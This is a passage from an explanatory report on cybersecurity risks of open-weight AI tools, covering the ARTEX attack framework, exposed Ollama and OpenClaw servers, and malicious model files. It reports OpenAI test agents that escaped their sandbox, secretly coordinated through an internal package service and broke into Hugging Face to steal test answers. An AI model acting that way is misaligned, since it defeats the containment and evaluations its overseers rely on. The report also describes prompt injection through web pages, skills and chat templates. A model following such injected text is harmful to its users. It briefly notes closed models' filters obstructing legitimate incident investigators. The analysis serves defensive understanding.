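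The best open model has caught up with closed models on CyberGym, where a model has to confirm flaws in source code by making the program fail. Closed models are still well ahead on ExploitBench, where a model has to turn a flaw into a working attack. Z.ai's figures don't look badly inflated, since its ExploitBench score for GLM-5.2 is only three points above CAISI's. If the two sets of scores are roughly comparable, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview, which was four months older. The gap between open and closed models is therefore nothing, four months, or six to seven months, depending on the test.

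A high CyberGym score doesn't mean that a model can find serious new flaws with little help. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) points out that the researchers behind CyberGym triggered 759 crashes in programs, but people who checked them confirmed only nine new flaws.

Another open model did much worse at building attacks. In July, the US and UK institutes tested Kimi K3 on the 41 ExploitBench tasks. It never achieved the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker chooses. The strongest closed models, with their safeguards off, did so about 20 times on average.

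Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by fine-tuning GLM-5.2 without changing its architecture, and more than doubled the ExploitBench score in two months. The company had rewarded the model for finding flaws, but its ability to exploit them grew more than Z.ai had intended. Anyone with GLM-5.2's weights could in principle have done the same, but a hobbyist with a LoRA adapter and a gaming card couldn't, because the work involved a model with 753 billion parameters and so many simulated workspaces for training that Z.ai used other agents to build them.

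OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to the launch by warning that open models with such skills would probably make attacks much more common. Both companies had a commercial interest in the argument, since OpenAI sells access to closed models and Z.ai was promoting an open one. AISI describes the gap between open and closed models as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before everyone else has similar abilities. Z.ai's delay added two weeks, which is useful to a software company that can fix a flaw in days, but many organisations take longer than two weeks to install an update.

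### ARTEX and the attacks of autumn 2026

A developer using the name Autumn-27 published ARTEX on GitHub in July 2026. Its stated purpose was penetration testing, in which security specialists attack a network with its owner's permission to find its weak points. The user describes a goal in ordinary language, and specialised agents turn it into commands and run them with little further instruction. Within ten weeks the project had an estimated 1,500 to 2,000 stars, more than 200 times the average for the applications Garcia and colleagues counted that were built on models with their safeguards removed.

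The FBI says attackers were using Artex by August against banks, governments, hospitals, energy companies and others around the world. Some gained administrator access less than three hours after choosing a target. Besides the thefts in South Korea, the FBI describes an attack on customers of ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other companies' computers. The attackers then tried to sign in to more than 2,250 of those customers' clients. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, reports that Microsoft attributed this attack to hackers backed by the Chinese state, and that Japanese financial institutions were also victims.

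Autumn-27 took the code down on 8 October and denied responsibility for the crimes. By then other people had copies, and somebody was selling a commercial version. In *ARTEX* (2026), written for the security company Censys, Lake counted 1,465 machines whose ARTEX control panels were open to the internet in early November. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a larger count by The Hacker News, which found 8,427 panels over the whole period from June to late November. Of these, 90 per cent first appeared after Autumn-27 had removed the code. Not all of the panels belong to attackers, since researchers and security testers run ARTEX too. Publicity about the attacks may also have attracted new users of both kinds.

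Until September, it was reasonable to doubt that AI had changed cyberattacks much. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, Jason Baker, a consultant at the security firm GuidePoint, said in June that much of the AI-made attack software he had seen wasn't very good. He thought attackers didn't yet have the skill to use AI as they wanted to. Martin (2026) noted on 22 September, in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, that software makers were publishing security fixes at record rates but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks.

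Two months later Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. It said attackers had become faster and cut their costs largely by using widely available frameworks, which they combine with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) says that the NCSC named five frameworks besides ARTEX, and that attackers had reportedly used ARTEX against the European Commission in October.

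American agencies described the same trend in early December. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools against federal, state and local bodies and critical infrastructure. On 5 December the FBI extended its ARTEX warning to similar frameworks. The title of the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) sounds more dramatic than its contents because a presidential order requires the agency to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

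None of the agencies has published figures showing how large the rise is. Some of the rise could come from better detection, since an organisation that knows what ARTEX traffic looks like will recognise attacks it would previously have attributed to ordinary hackers. People have also blamed AI for events it may have had nothing to do with. The FBI issued its November alert about ARTEX just as a series of technology outages began, but Stanton (2026), in *What is ARTEX?*, found no evidence of a connection.

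### Which models the attackers used

It seems common for the model behind an attack to be unknown, but the FBI's December warning gives no count of incidents, so we can't calculate how often this happens. Greig names the framework used in each of the attacks in South Korea and Japan and on ConnectWise, but never the model. ARTEX sometimes leaves its name in a victim's records, but the model usually leaves nothing there because it runs on the attacker's computer or a provider's, and the victim sees only the resulting commands.

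Investigators can learn more when they can examine an attacker's own copy of ARTEX. The FBI says that Chinese models are the most common in such copies, and that DeepSeek's Flash models dominate. It gives no percentages, and attackers whose systems investigators can examine may be more careless than the rest. The FBI also groups DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi and the American model Grok together as "open-source or Chinese-origin", which makes it harder to separate open models from closed ones.

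DeepSeek publishes the weights of its Flash models, so the most common choice seems to be an open-weight one. According to the FBI, attackers chose these models because they were capable enough, cheap, and showed no noticeable safeguards when the user presented the work as penetration testing. Tests of other open models found the same weakness. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious requests that CAISI gave it, but it never refused to build an attack in the ten ExploitBench tasks that CAISI used to test its safeguards. It also refused none of the non-profit SaferAI's own offensive tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

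The FBI doesn't list freedom from monitoring among its reasons, although many people expected it to be the main attraction. In June, Saxe argued in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that hackers had avoided the best models because providers log everything, which would expose the methods and targets of anyone caught later. GLM-5.2 removed this deterrent because attackers could run it privately.

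Running it privately takes expensive equipment, though. Saxe suggests eight Nvidia H200 processors, which would probably cost more than the $200,000 set of H100s that Llama 3.1 405B needed. Compressed versions need less hardware. ARTEX normally connects to a model through a provider's service, so many of the attackers using DeepSeek may have sent all their requests through a company that could have read them. Saxe expects criminals to solve this problem by selling one another access to privately hosted open models.

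Attackers can also use closed models without identifying themselves, by stealing accounts. Amazon found groups linked to China using ARTEX to steal credentials for AI services, then charging the search for more to the stolen accounts. The attacker pays nothing, and the provider's records point to the wrong customer. But the provider can still notice the strange activity and close the account, whereas nobody can cut off access to a downloaded model.

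Prices can matter to attackers who do pay. The security company CrowdStrike linked one group to a campaign in October against more than 200 organisations. If each attack had used as many tokens as an attack on AISI's simulated network, 200 of them would have cost about $17,000 with Opus and $238 with V4-Pro. A state could afford either, but the difference would matter to a small criminal group that expects most of its attempts to fail.

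### What the frameworks add

The NCSC said that the weaknesses attackers exploited were not new, and that a typical attacker could already get the tools the AI agents used. It still said the frameworks made attackers more capable. They search more thoroughly than people do, learn immediately from failed attempts, and cost so little that attackers can run many at once. They are also noisy and therefore easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that future versions might be stealthier.

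The FBI also says that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise carry out complex attacks. The published cases support this less well than they support the claim that it speeds up attacks. Several of the users that companies have identified belong to groups linked to the Chinese state. These groups could break into networks before ARTEX existed, and the tool saved them time. Unskilled users may well exist, but nobody has yet described one in detail.

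The best evidence that a framework can make a large difference comes from a defensive experiment. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared how well ten professionals, six existing AI agents and a new framework called ARTEMIS found weaknesses in a real university network of about 8,000 machines. ARTEMIS came second overall, behind one professional, while existing agents such as OpenAI's Codex did worse than most of the professionals. The choice of models could explain part of the gap, but ARTEMIS was new mainly in how it divided up and directed the work. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) mentions a similar claim by the security company Aisle, which said that the agent software it sells was beating Mythos in several tests.

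AISI couldn't tell whether models stalled in its simulated network because they didn't know how to take the next step or because they lost track of a long plan. A framework can help models keep track of a plan by dividing it into smaller jobs. If GLM-5.2 stopped at step 11 because it lost track, better free software could make existing open models more dangerous without any change to their weights, and the estimates of the gap in months wouldn't reflect that increase.

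### What defenders gain

After an intrusion in 2026, Hugging Face's investigators tried to use closed American models to work out what had happened, but the models' safeguards interfered, so they used GLM-5.2 instead, according to Axios. Investigators have to discuss attack code, and a provider's filter can easily misclassify this as an attempt to write it. With a downloaded model, defenders don't have to persuade a provider that their work is legitimate, and they can keep evidence of the break-in on their own machines.

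Open models also seem to be relatively good at the security tasks defenders need most. The security companies Semgrep and Graphistry found GLM-5.2 about as good as leading American models at finding flaws and investigating incidents. Similarly, GLM-5.3 scores as well as the closed models at confirming flaws but worse at building attacks. Defenders can often repair a flaw once it is confirmed, while attackers still have to build an attack. This advantage is limited, however, because many attacks exploit passwords and settings and don't require discovering a new flaw.

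Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, in software that includes the Linux kernel. It also offers to scan open-source projects' code for their maintainers, using a GLM model. According to Baptista and Chen, the company argues that advanced defensive tools should be available to these maintainers and to small security teams, not only to the customers a few closed laboratories choose.

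A small firm can afford the computing. Suppose the two developers of the clinic's assistant have written 50,000 lines of code, at about ten tokens a line. At Z.ai's prices of $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens, a hosted GLM-5.3 could read all of it 20 times and write a million tokens of analysis for under $20. Checking the results is the greater burden. At ten minutes each, going through the 759 crashes in the CyberGym research would take more than 126 hours, or 14 hours for each new flaw. A large company can give this work to a security team, but the two developers would have to stop working on their product to do it.

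Security teams can also run frameworks like ARTEX against their own networks, which was ARTEX's stated purpose. In its December warning, the FBI recommends automated testing to find routes into a network before an attacker does, because occasional manual tests no longer show how well an organisation would withstand a fast, automated attack.

Dave Chismon of the NCSC expects attackers to gain more than defenders for now, because organisations can't yet use AI as freely. An attacker loses little if an agent fails a hundred times, but a defender's agent can cause the damage it is meant to prevent by shutting down the wrong server, so someone usually has to approve its actions.

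Defenders also need time to install fixes, and attackers can use that time. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had taken security fixes for Firefox that were public but hadn't yet reached users and turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Those users needed the update sooner. A faster model for finding flaws wouldn't have protected them, because the developers had already found and fixed the flaws.

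The NCSC's advice is mostly to do what security specialists have recommended for years, because good practice would have prevented nearly everything the NCSC has seen. A forgotten access key might once have gone unnoticed for years, but an agent can now find it in minutes. Removing the key doesn't require an AI model, but somebody at the organisation has to know it exists.

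## What risks come with running the tools on one's own machines?

A clinic that runs its AI assistant on its own workstation gives up the supervision that comes with a hosted model. A company such as OpenAI or Anthropic can require customers to open an account, limit how much they use, filter their requests and keep logs. It also employs people who look for fraud and hacking, and it can withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. A runtime such as Ollama comes with almost none of this provider-side monitoring.

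The clinic's developers can rebuild some of this for their own users, with logins, logs, a cap on each person's questions and the safety filter that IBM recommends. But they can't replace an abuse team. A provider with millions of customers can notice forty new accounts sending versions of the same scam message, whereas the developers see only their thirty users. IBM also couldn't withdraw Granite if it discovered a serious problem. It could publish a warning and a corrected version, but the old file would keep working wherever someone had saved it.

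All these measures depend on the person running the model choosing to use them. Nobody outside can make a fraudster who runs a model at home keep logs or install a filter. *Silent Brothers*, a report by SentinelLABS, a security company's research team, points out that a cloud company can shut down a server it rents out, but there is often no comparable way to stop a machine in a private house.

Privacy is protected because a model's developer can't see how people use it on their own machines. If the developer could check all local use for signs of fraud, it could also read the patients' words that the therapist on r/LocalLLaMA keeps on a local machine.

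### Servers open to the internet

Running a model locally keeps its conversations private only if strangers can't reach it. A standard Ollama installation accepts requests only from the same computer. An office that wants to share one graphics card has to change a setting so that other computers can connect, and without a firewall, that change can open the server to the internet.

People who install Ollama through Docker, a popular way of packaging software, may open it to outside connections without choosing to. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Ollama in the Wild* that the official Docker package accepts connections from any network by default. Ollama has no built-in login, so anyone who finds an exposed server can use its models or delete them.

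SentinelLABS and the security company Censys searched for such servers over 293 days and recorded 7.23 million sightings of 175,108 different hosts (machines identified by their internet addresses) in 130 countries. Most hosts were seen only intermittently, and 36 per cent appeared just once. About 23,000 hosts, or 13 per cent, produced nearly 76 per cent of the sightings, an average of about 240 each. A stranger who wanted a dependable server would mostly be interested in these 23,000.

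SentinelLABS sees the most serious risk in the 48 per cent of hosts that advertised the ability to call other software. Ollama lists this ability for any model that can write tool requests in the right format, even if the owner hasn't connected it to any tools. The clinic's Granite would have been listed this way on the first evening, when it was a plain chatbot. Without an agent framework to carry out the requests, someone who reaches the Ollama server gets back only text. The scan didn't measure how many hosts would let a stranger open files or send messages, but the share is probably much lower.

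At least 201 hosts, or about one in 870, had standard prompts that told the model to drop its safeguards. The true number is probably higher, because SentinelLABS could read only the prompts that servers exposed. The figure also leaves out models whose weights someone has altered to prevent refusals, since these need no such prompt.

An exposed server also gives strangers free use of the owner's graphics card and electricity. SentinelLABS suggests spam and disinformation as likely uses, but the money saved would be small, because the most common models on these hosts had 14 billion parameters or fewer, and small models are very cheap to rent. At OpenRouter's price for the previous Granite 8B, with output tokens at five times the price of input, 100,000 scam emails of 300 tokens each would cost about $7.50. A criminal would gain more from not needing an account, because the server doesn't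 have to record who asked for the emails.

### How many there are

Estimates of the number of exposed Ollama servers range from 1,500 to 300,000. The lowest comes from Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) and the highest from Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026), a security company's warning about a flaw in the software. They differ mainly because researchers counted different things:

| What the researchers counted | Number |
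|---|---|
| Hosts that answered a test question in September 2025 (Censys) | 1,500 |
| Hosts visible on one day that month, without suspected decoys (Censys) | 10,600 |
| All hosts visible on that day (Censys) | 21,100 |
| Addresses visible on an average day, February 2025 to February 2026 (Xu and colleagues) | 13,254 |
| Addresses seen at least once in that year (Xu and colleagues) | 152,137 |
| Hosts seen at least once in 293 days (SentinelLABS) | 175,108 |
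| Servers facing the internet, May 2026 (Cyera) | about 300,000 |

The long-term totals are much higher than the daily counts because the addresses keep changing. In Xu and colleagues' daily scans, 26 per cent of addresses appeared on only one day, and the median address appeared on five days. Many home internet connections get a new address from time to time, so one computer can be counted several times in a long-term total. The daily count is a better guide to how many servers an attacker could find at any moment. It rose by 53 per cent over the year, to 16,059. Cyera's estimate is nearly 19 times that figure and dates from only three months later, so it is more likely to be a running total than the number of servers online at once.

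Even a daily count can be too high, because it can include honeypots, decoys that security companies set up to attract and study attackers. More than half of the hosts Censys found were on one of Amazon's networks, and most of those ran at least 49 different services, far more than a normal server does. Censys concluded that many were honeypots. After removing the suspicious hosts, it sent two harmless questions to the remaining 10,600, and one in seven responded to at least one. Some responses described the system's purpose as helping people with their mental health, so its users may have been typing in very private things.

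None of these numbers shows what share of Ollama's users have exposed a server, because nobody knows how many people run the program.

### Servers that nobody updates

People who run their own server have to update its software themselves, which a provider would do for them on a hosted service. Xu and colleagues followed servers running old versions of Ollama that lacked fixes for five known flaws. By February 2026, at most 2.9 per cent had installed a fixed version. Depending on the flaw, between 30 and 65 per cent had disappeared, and the rest were still running an old version.

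The share of servers with outdated software still fell for most of the flaws, because new servers usually ran a recent version. The exception was a 2024 flaw that can let an attacker run programs on the server. The share of servers running versions too old to include the fix rose from 7.9 to 9.3 per cent. An old version doesn't prove that an attack would work, since that also depends on how the owner has configured the server.

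Xu and colleagues think some owners set up a server and then leave it alone. Decoys set up by security companies could also explain part of the pattern. A single version from 2024 caused the rise, and by January 2026 the most common model, on about 40 per cent of the servers, was a tiny one with 135 million parameters. A company building a decoy might well choose an old version with known flaws and a model that needs very little computing power. Xu and colleagues don't report removing decoys from their data.

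### When the exposed program is an agent

OpenClaw is a free agent that people run on their own machines to read their messages, browse the web and operate other programs. It became very popular in late January 2026. On 25 January, a security researcher reported hundreds of OpenClaw control pages open to the internet, according to MITRE (2026), a non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems. The researcher could read passwords and access keys for the services connected to the agents. The researcher also used the chat window to get an agent to use its tools, and gained full administrator rights inside the container, the closed-off environment where the agent ran.

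Someone who finds an exposed server running only Ollama can use the model, but the owner's email and files are usually stored elsewhere. An agent has access to that data because it needs it to do its work. HackingPassion, a security website, reports that a researcher named O'Reilly found keys for OpenAI's and Anthropic's services on exposed OpenClaw servers, along with access to Telegram and Slack accounts and months of private messages.

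Accounts differ on why so many agents were open. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that OpenClaw's control page accepted connections from every network unless the owner restricted it, the opposite of Ollama's default. HackingPassion attributes the problem to OpenClaw trusting any request that seemed to come from the same computer. Most owners ran it behind another program that handled web traffic, which made every outside request look local. The two explanations could apply to different servers.

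Counts of exposed OpenClaw copies vary as widely as those for Ollama. Censys found more than 21,000 on 31 January, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw’s Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet* (2026). *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying AI agents, cites a later figure of about 500,000. More than 30,000 of those had serious security problems, and more than 15,000, about 3 per cent, had a known flaw that would let an attacker run code on them.

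Even if an agent isn't exposed, attackers can reach it by putting instructions in something it will read, which is called prompt injection. In February, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer showed that a web page with hidden instructions could make OpenClaw run commands and keep following the attacker's orders. MITRE blames the agent's design. OpenClaw stored text from websites in the same memory as its owner's commands without marking which to trust, and it could delete files or send data elsewhere without anyone's approval.

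Attackers can also get in through add-ons, which OpenClaw calls skills. In January, researchers uploaded a test skill with a hidden instruction that could run code on the user's computer. They also exploited weaknesses in the site that distributes skills to make theirs look trustworthy, and it recorded more than 4,000 downloads within an hour. Criminals later carried out the same kind of attack. *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes several harmful skills, including two that steal data such as passwords from Macs.

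A small team can avoid much of this. MITRE advises limiting an agent's permissions, logging its actions, keeping untrusted text from triggering tools and having a person approve anything destructive. The clinic's assistant already follows part of this advice, since it can't send the letters it drafts.

### Model files that carry code

Downloading a model can also bring an attacker's software onto a machine. Many older model files use pickle, a standard way of saving data in the programming language Python. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved data. *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs* (Nabeel and Starov, 2025) explains that an attacker can change these instructions to run any code when a user loads the file.

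Newer formats such as safetensors store a model's weights without executable code, so loading a file doesn't run code from it. TensorFlow's current format also excludes arbitrary Python code, but it stores the model's calculations as well as its weights. According to TensorFlow's security documentation, users should still treat a model as a program.

GGUF, the format that llama.cpp and Ollama use, doesn't run Python code on loading either, but its files can contain hidden data. The start of the file gives the location of the weights, and the runtime ignores everything after them. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) notes that an attacker can therefore store a program at the end without affecting the model. The safetensors loader rejects files with such extra data.

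Safetensors doesn't remove every risk, because models in both formats come with a chat template, a short script that arranges a conversation into the text the model reads. An attacker can change this script to add instructions to the user's question without showing them in the chat window.

### Five malicious models among 3.27 million

On 26 November 2026, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models, the work of two attackers. By the next day, the five models had 2,428 downloads in total.

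One attacker had uploaded two "uncensored" models, each with a hidden program that gives an outsider control of a Windows computer. The program can't start by itself, so on the day of the scan the attacker changed both models' templates to make their output include a request for the user to run a command that starts the program. The other attacker targeted people who use coding agents. When a certain phrase appeared in a conversation, the template added a false instruction to download and run a script.

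The five repositories make up about one in 650,000. Düzgün's title mentions more than 2,400 victims, but that figure is the number of downloads, not people. Many people probably downloaded the two uncensored models before the attacker changed the templates, in which case their copies would never have produced a request to run anything.

The scan understates the problem in one way, because it covered only what was still online. In May 2026 a fake OpenAI repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list before the company removed it. CipherWatch's *Fake OpenAI Repository on Hugging Face Reached #1 Trending* (2026) reports that 244,000 users received its password-stealing software, a hundred times the number of downloads Düzgün found. That figure probably also counts downloads rather than users, but even a tenth of it would far exceed the total for the five models in November.

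A safer file format wouldn't have helped those users. The repository included a script that, when run, downloaded the malicious program from another website, so a scan of the repository's own files could miss it.

The clinic's developers also took a risk when they downloaded a volunteer's GGUF copy of Granite, because IBM's signature doesn't cover that copy. Trusting an experienced volunteer whose files many other people use is reasonable, but the developers could be more certain if they made the compressed copy themselves from IBM's signed files, using the free converter that comes with llama.cpp.

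### Applications hosted on hubs

Developers can also copy the code of an app on a hub, such as one of Hugging Face's Spaces, and run it on their own machines. Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Space is My Zone*, examined 972,546 public apps on three hubs, nearly all of them on Hugging Face. They collected the apps between September 2024 and December 2025 and used a program to search them for security problems:

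| Problem | Number | Share of apps |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated interface library with a known serious flaw | 139,475 | 14.3% |
| Passwords or access keys left in the app's files | 4,846 | 0.5% |
| Flaws that let a user run commands on the app's server | about 400 | 0.04% |
| Secret keys written to logs | about 180 | 0.02% |
| Hidden cryptocurrency mining | 43 | 0.004% |
| Backdoors | 27 | 0.003% |

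The two approximate figures are estimates from Gu and colleagues' manual checks. Their program flagged 1,442 possible flaws of the first kind, and they confirmed 83 of the 300 they examined. It also flagged 936 apps for secret keys in logs, and they confirmed 94 of the 500 they examined. The 14.3 per cent is based only on version numbers, so it includes apps that an attacker couldn't exploit in practice.

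Carelessness was far more common than malice. Only about one app in 36,000 had a backdoor, a hidden way for an attacker to control it. But backdoors can spread when developers copy apps. One app had contained a backdoor for a year, and another developer duplicated the app, apparently without noticing.

Gu and colleagues also found that any Hugging Face user could read the running logs of any public Space, although the website showed the log button only to the Space's developer. At least 9,372 apps logged what users typed, and 62 of these logged medical information such as patients' histories. If the clinic's developers had tested their assistant as a public Space with real referral letters, strangers might have been able to read the letters. The researchers reported their findings to the hubs and the affected developers.

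### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 attackers broke into Hugging Face through a dataset, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Hugging Face's software processes the datasets that people upload, and this one exploited two weaknesses to run code on one of the company's machines. From there the attackers collected passwords and spread to several groups of servers over a weekend. They reached some internal datasets and several of the company's access keys. Hugging Face found no sign that they had changed any public model, dataset or Space.

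The attackers were AI agents, and Hugging Face didn't know at first whose they were. Five days after the company announced the intrusion, OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's most advanced models had escaped from a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test they were taking.

The test measured how well agents could find and exploit software flaws. Arntz (2026) writes in *The AI agent swarm that attacked Hugging Face is a warning* that OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, often without internet access or any way to communicate. They got around this by leaving files for one another on an internal service for software packages. METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study the risks of advanced AI, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way. About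 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), so most never joined in. One agent set up the message board and later handed its work to a successor, which assigned jobs to the others. Hugging Face traced about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, or roughly 160 an hour.

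In this attack, agents that OpenAI was running in its own tests broke into another company, even though OpenAI had more control over them than any provider has over a customer. A lack of provider monitoring on private machines did not contribute to the attack, and having fewer open-weight models would not have prevented it.

The intruders got in through the same kind of weakness as in pickle files, where software that should only have read data ran code that came with it. Hugging Face's investigators used an open model, GLM-5.2, to analyse this intrusion.

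The greatest danger to small developers was that the agents would replace a popular model file, though they apparently didn't. Scripts worldwide fetch models from Hugging Face by name, so a replaced file could reach thousands of machines within days. Hugging Face closed the two weaknesses, rebuilt the affected servers and advised users to replace their access keys and check their accounts for recent activity.

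## Do open tools add risk beyond what already exists?

A criminal who used an open tool might have committed the same crime without it. Scammers can write convincing emails by hand, and hackers can rent a closed model. The harm people do with open tools is therefore larger than the harm the tools add. Researchers use the term "marginal risk" for the harm an open release adds beyond what people could already do by other means.

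The case for restricting open tools rests on five premises:

1. The tools lower the cost of a harmful act.
2. Cost or skill was holding some people back.
3. Closed services and older software are not equal substitutes.
4. Restricting the tools would put the barrier back.
5. The harm avoided would exceed the benefits lost.

If the first three are true, open tools add risk, but restricting them is worthwhile only if the other two are true as well. People often argue about the risk and the restriction together, but someone can believe that free hacking agents make the world more dangerous and still think a ban would be useless, which is roughly Uren's view.

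Plenty of evidence, from 15-minute adapters to ARTEX, shows that the tools reduce the resources people need. The other premises are harder to test because testing them requires a comparison with a world without the tools.

### The marginal risk framework

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed six steps for making this comparison. They adapted them from threat modelling, a method that security specialists use to work out who might attack a system and how. One of their own examples is the use of AI to find flaws in software:

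1. Describe the threat and who would carry it out. Anyone from a lone hacker to a government might search for flaws this way.
2. Estimate the risk without open models. Attackers already had fuzzers, which feed a program unexpected input until it crashes, and Metasploit, a free toolkit for testing break-ins.
3. List the existing defences. Companies layer their protections so that one flaw isn't enough, and many pay outsiders to report flaws.
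4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which criminals had successfully used one for this purpose. They also doubted that the provider of a closed model could reliably tell criminal use from honest use.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond. Language models had already helped a fuzzing tool called OSS-Fuzz test more code.
6. State the assumptions. The main one was that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would invest in using them.

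Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low. That was reasonable in February 2024, but two steps of their assessment would now give different results. The FBI has found attackers using DeepSeek's open models to break into real networks, and anyone can download a model that is only months behind the best closed ones.

### What the studies left out

Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, against their six steps. Six were incomplete, and four of those, on phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons, had no evidence of marginal risk. An incomplete study can still be right about the danger, but it can't show by itself that open models increase it.

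The MIT study of biological weapons found that an open model could give accurate information about viruses capable of causing a pandemic, but it didn't check how much of this people could find with a search engine. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI research, calls the study a cautionary tale. Two later studies made this comparison and found that language models gave no significant advantage over the internet. Both tested models from 2024 or earlier, so they provide little evidence about current ones.

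Marginal risk has since become the usual standard. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a high-level consensus that people should judge openness by it. But researchers still seldom measure it. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write that most evaluations lack a systematic comparison with existing tools and closed models. Their team came from Concordia AI, a social enterprise, and Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) also treats the added risk of open models over closed ones as unclear.

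Before releasing its Inkling models, the start-up Thinking Machines compared them with open models that people could already download. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that Thinking Machines ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and fine-tuned versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests. Even these versions were no more capable than the existing open models at dangerous biology, chemistry or hacking tasks. The company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk.

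This is a careful test, but it compares a new open model with other open models. If every developer does this, each release can look acceptable while the total risk keeps growing. Suppose each new model raises the risk by 5 per cent, which its developer considers too small to matter. After ten releases, the risk would be 63 per cent higher. Tse and colleagues warn about this effect and recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend.

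Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledged that their framework can't weigh added risk against added benefits or account for dangers that nobody has thought of. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that the absence of a catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety, and that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake. The argument is reasonable, but it would apply to nearly any new technology, so it can't show which releases to stop.

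### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose 1,000 fraudsters each make 100 attempts a year and succeed in 1 per cent of them, which gives 1,000 successful frauds. Somebody then publishes a free tool. It attracts newcomers, who also make 100 attempts each, but defenders use it to improve their filters. The new total is

(1,000 + newcomers × 100 × their success rate) × (1 − share that defenders now stop).

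All the numbers in this table are invented:

| Newcomers | Their success rate | Share defenders now stop | Successful frauds a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0% | 1,000 |
| 200 | 0.5% | 5% | 1,045 |
| 200 | 0.5% | 10% | 990 |
| 200 | 1% | 10% | 1,080 |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 10% | 1,350 |

With 200 unskilled newcomers, the tool increases fraud if defenders stop 5 per cent more of it, but reduces fraud if they stop 10 per cent more. For most real crimes, nobody knows these numbers well enough to say which row applies.

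The effect of an open tool also depends on what people would have used without it. If half of the 200 unskilled newcomers would have used a closed service anyway, the tool has added only 100. With defenders stopping 5 per cent, the total is then about 998, slightly below the starting figure. Likewise, if defenders could have built equally good filters with a closed model, those filters don't count as a benefit of the open tool.

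People who defend open models on internet forums often say that bad actors will exist regardless. This is a good argument if it means that determined criminals would switch to another tool and do just as well. But a tool can also draw in new criminals and make existing ones more effective. Suppose a tool attracted 200 unskilled newcomers to fraud and raised existing fraudsters' success rate from 1 to 1.2 per cent. If the existing fraudsters made 100,000 attempts a year, they would commit 200 more frauds, twice as many as the newcomers would commit.

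### Sexual deepfakes

People made fake sexual pictures long before open image generators existed. They used Photoshop, and later face-swapping programs. A bot on Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women by 2020.

Kapoor and colleagues still judged the marginal risk of open models to be considerable. Anyone who downloads a finished adapter can make convincing fakes of a particular person without the skill that Photoshop requires. Closed image generators are less useful for this because their developers can block such requests, while users of an open generator can easily get around the block. A closed service that ignored the problem might be just as useful to offenders, but the authorities would know which company to hold responsible.

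It is too late to keep the generators themselves out of offenders' hands, since many run on an ordinary laptop or even a phone. Kapoor and colleagues think a crackdown on models tailored for this purpose is feasible and justified. The public would lose almost nothing, because an adapter that undresses a named woman without her consent has hardly any legitimate use. Restricting LoRA or Diffusers would be much harder to justify, because the clinic's developers would lose a cheap way to train their assistant and offenders would keep the copies they already have.

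### Fraud and phishing

There is little reason to worry that open tools add to routine fraud, because closed models are nearly as useful for it. A fraudster can ask any chatbot for a polite reminder about an unpaid invoice. The request looks the same as one from an honest business, so the provider can't refuse it without annoying its customers.

Cost isn't much of a barrier either. Suppose a fraudster has a model read 3,000 tokens about each of 100,000 targets and write each one a 300-token personal email. At the prices assumed for the clinic's commercial service, $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, this would cost $900, or less than a cent per email. The small open model on OpenRouter would do it for about $22.50, but the saving hardly matters to someone who hopes to steal thousands of dollars from each victim. Fraudsters still have to get past spam filters, which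 can catch a phishing email whether a person or a model wrote it, and then collect the money.

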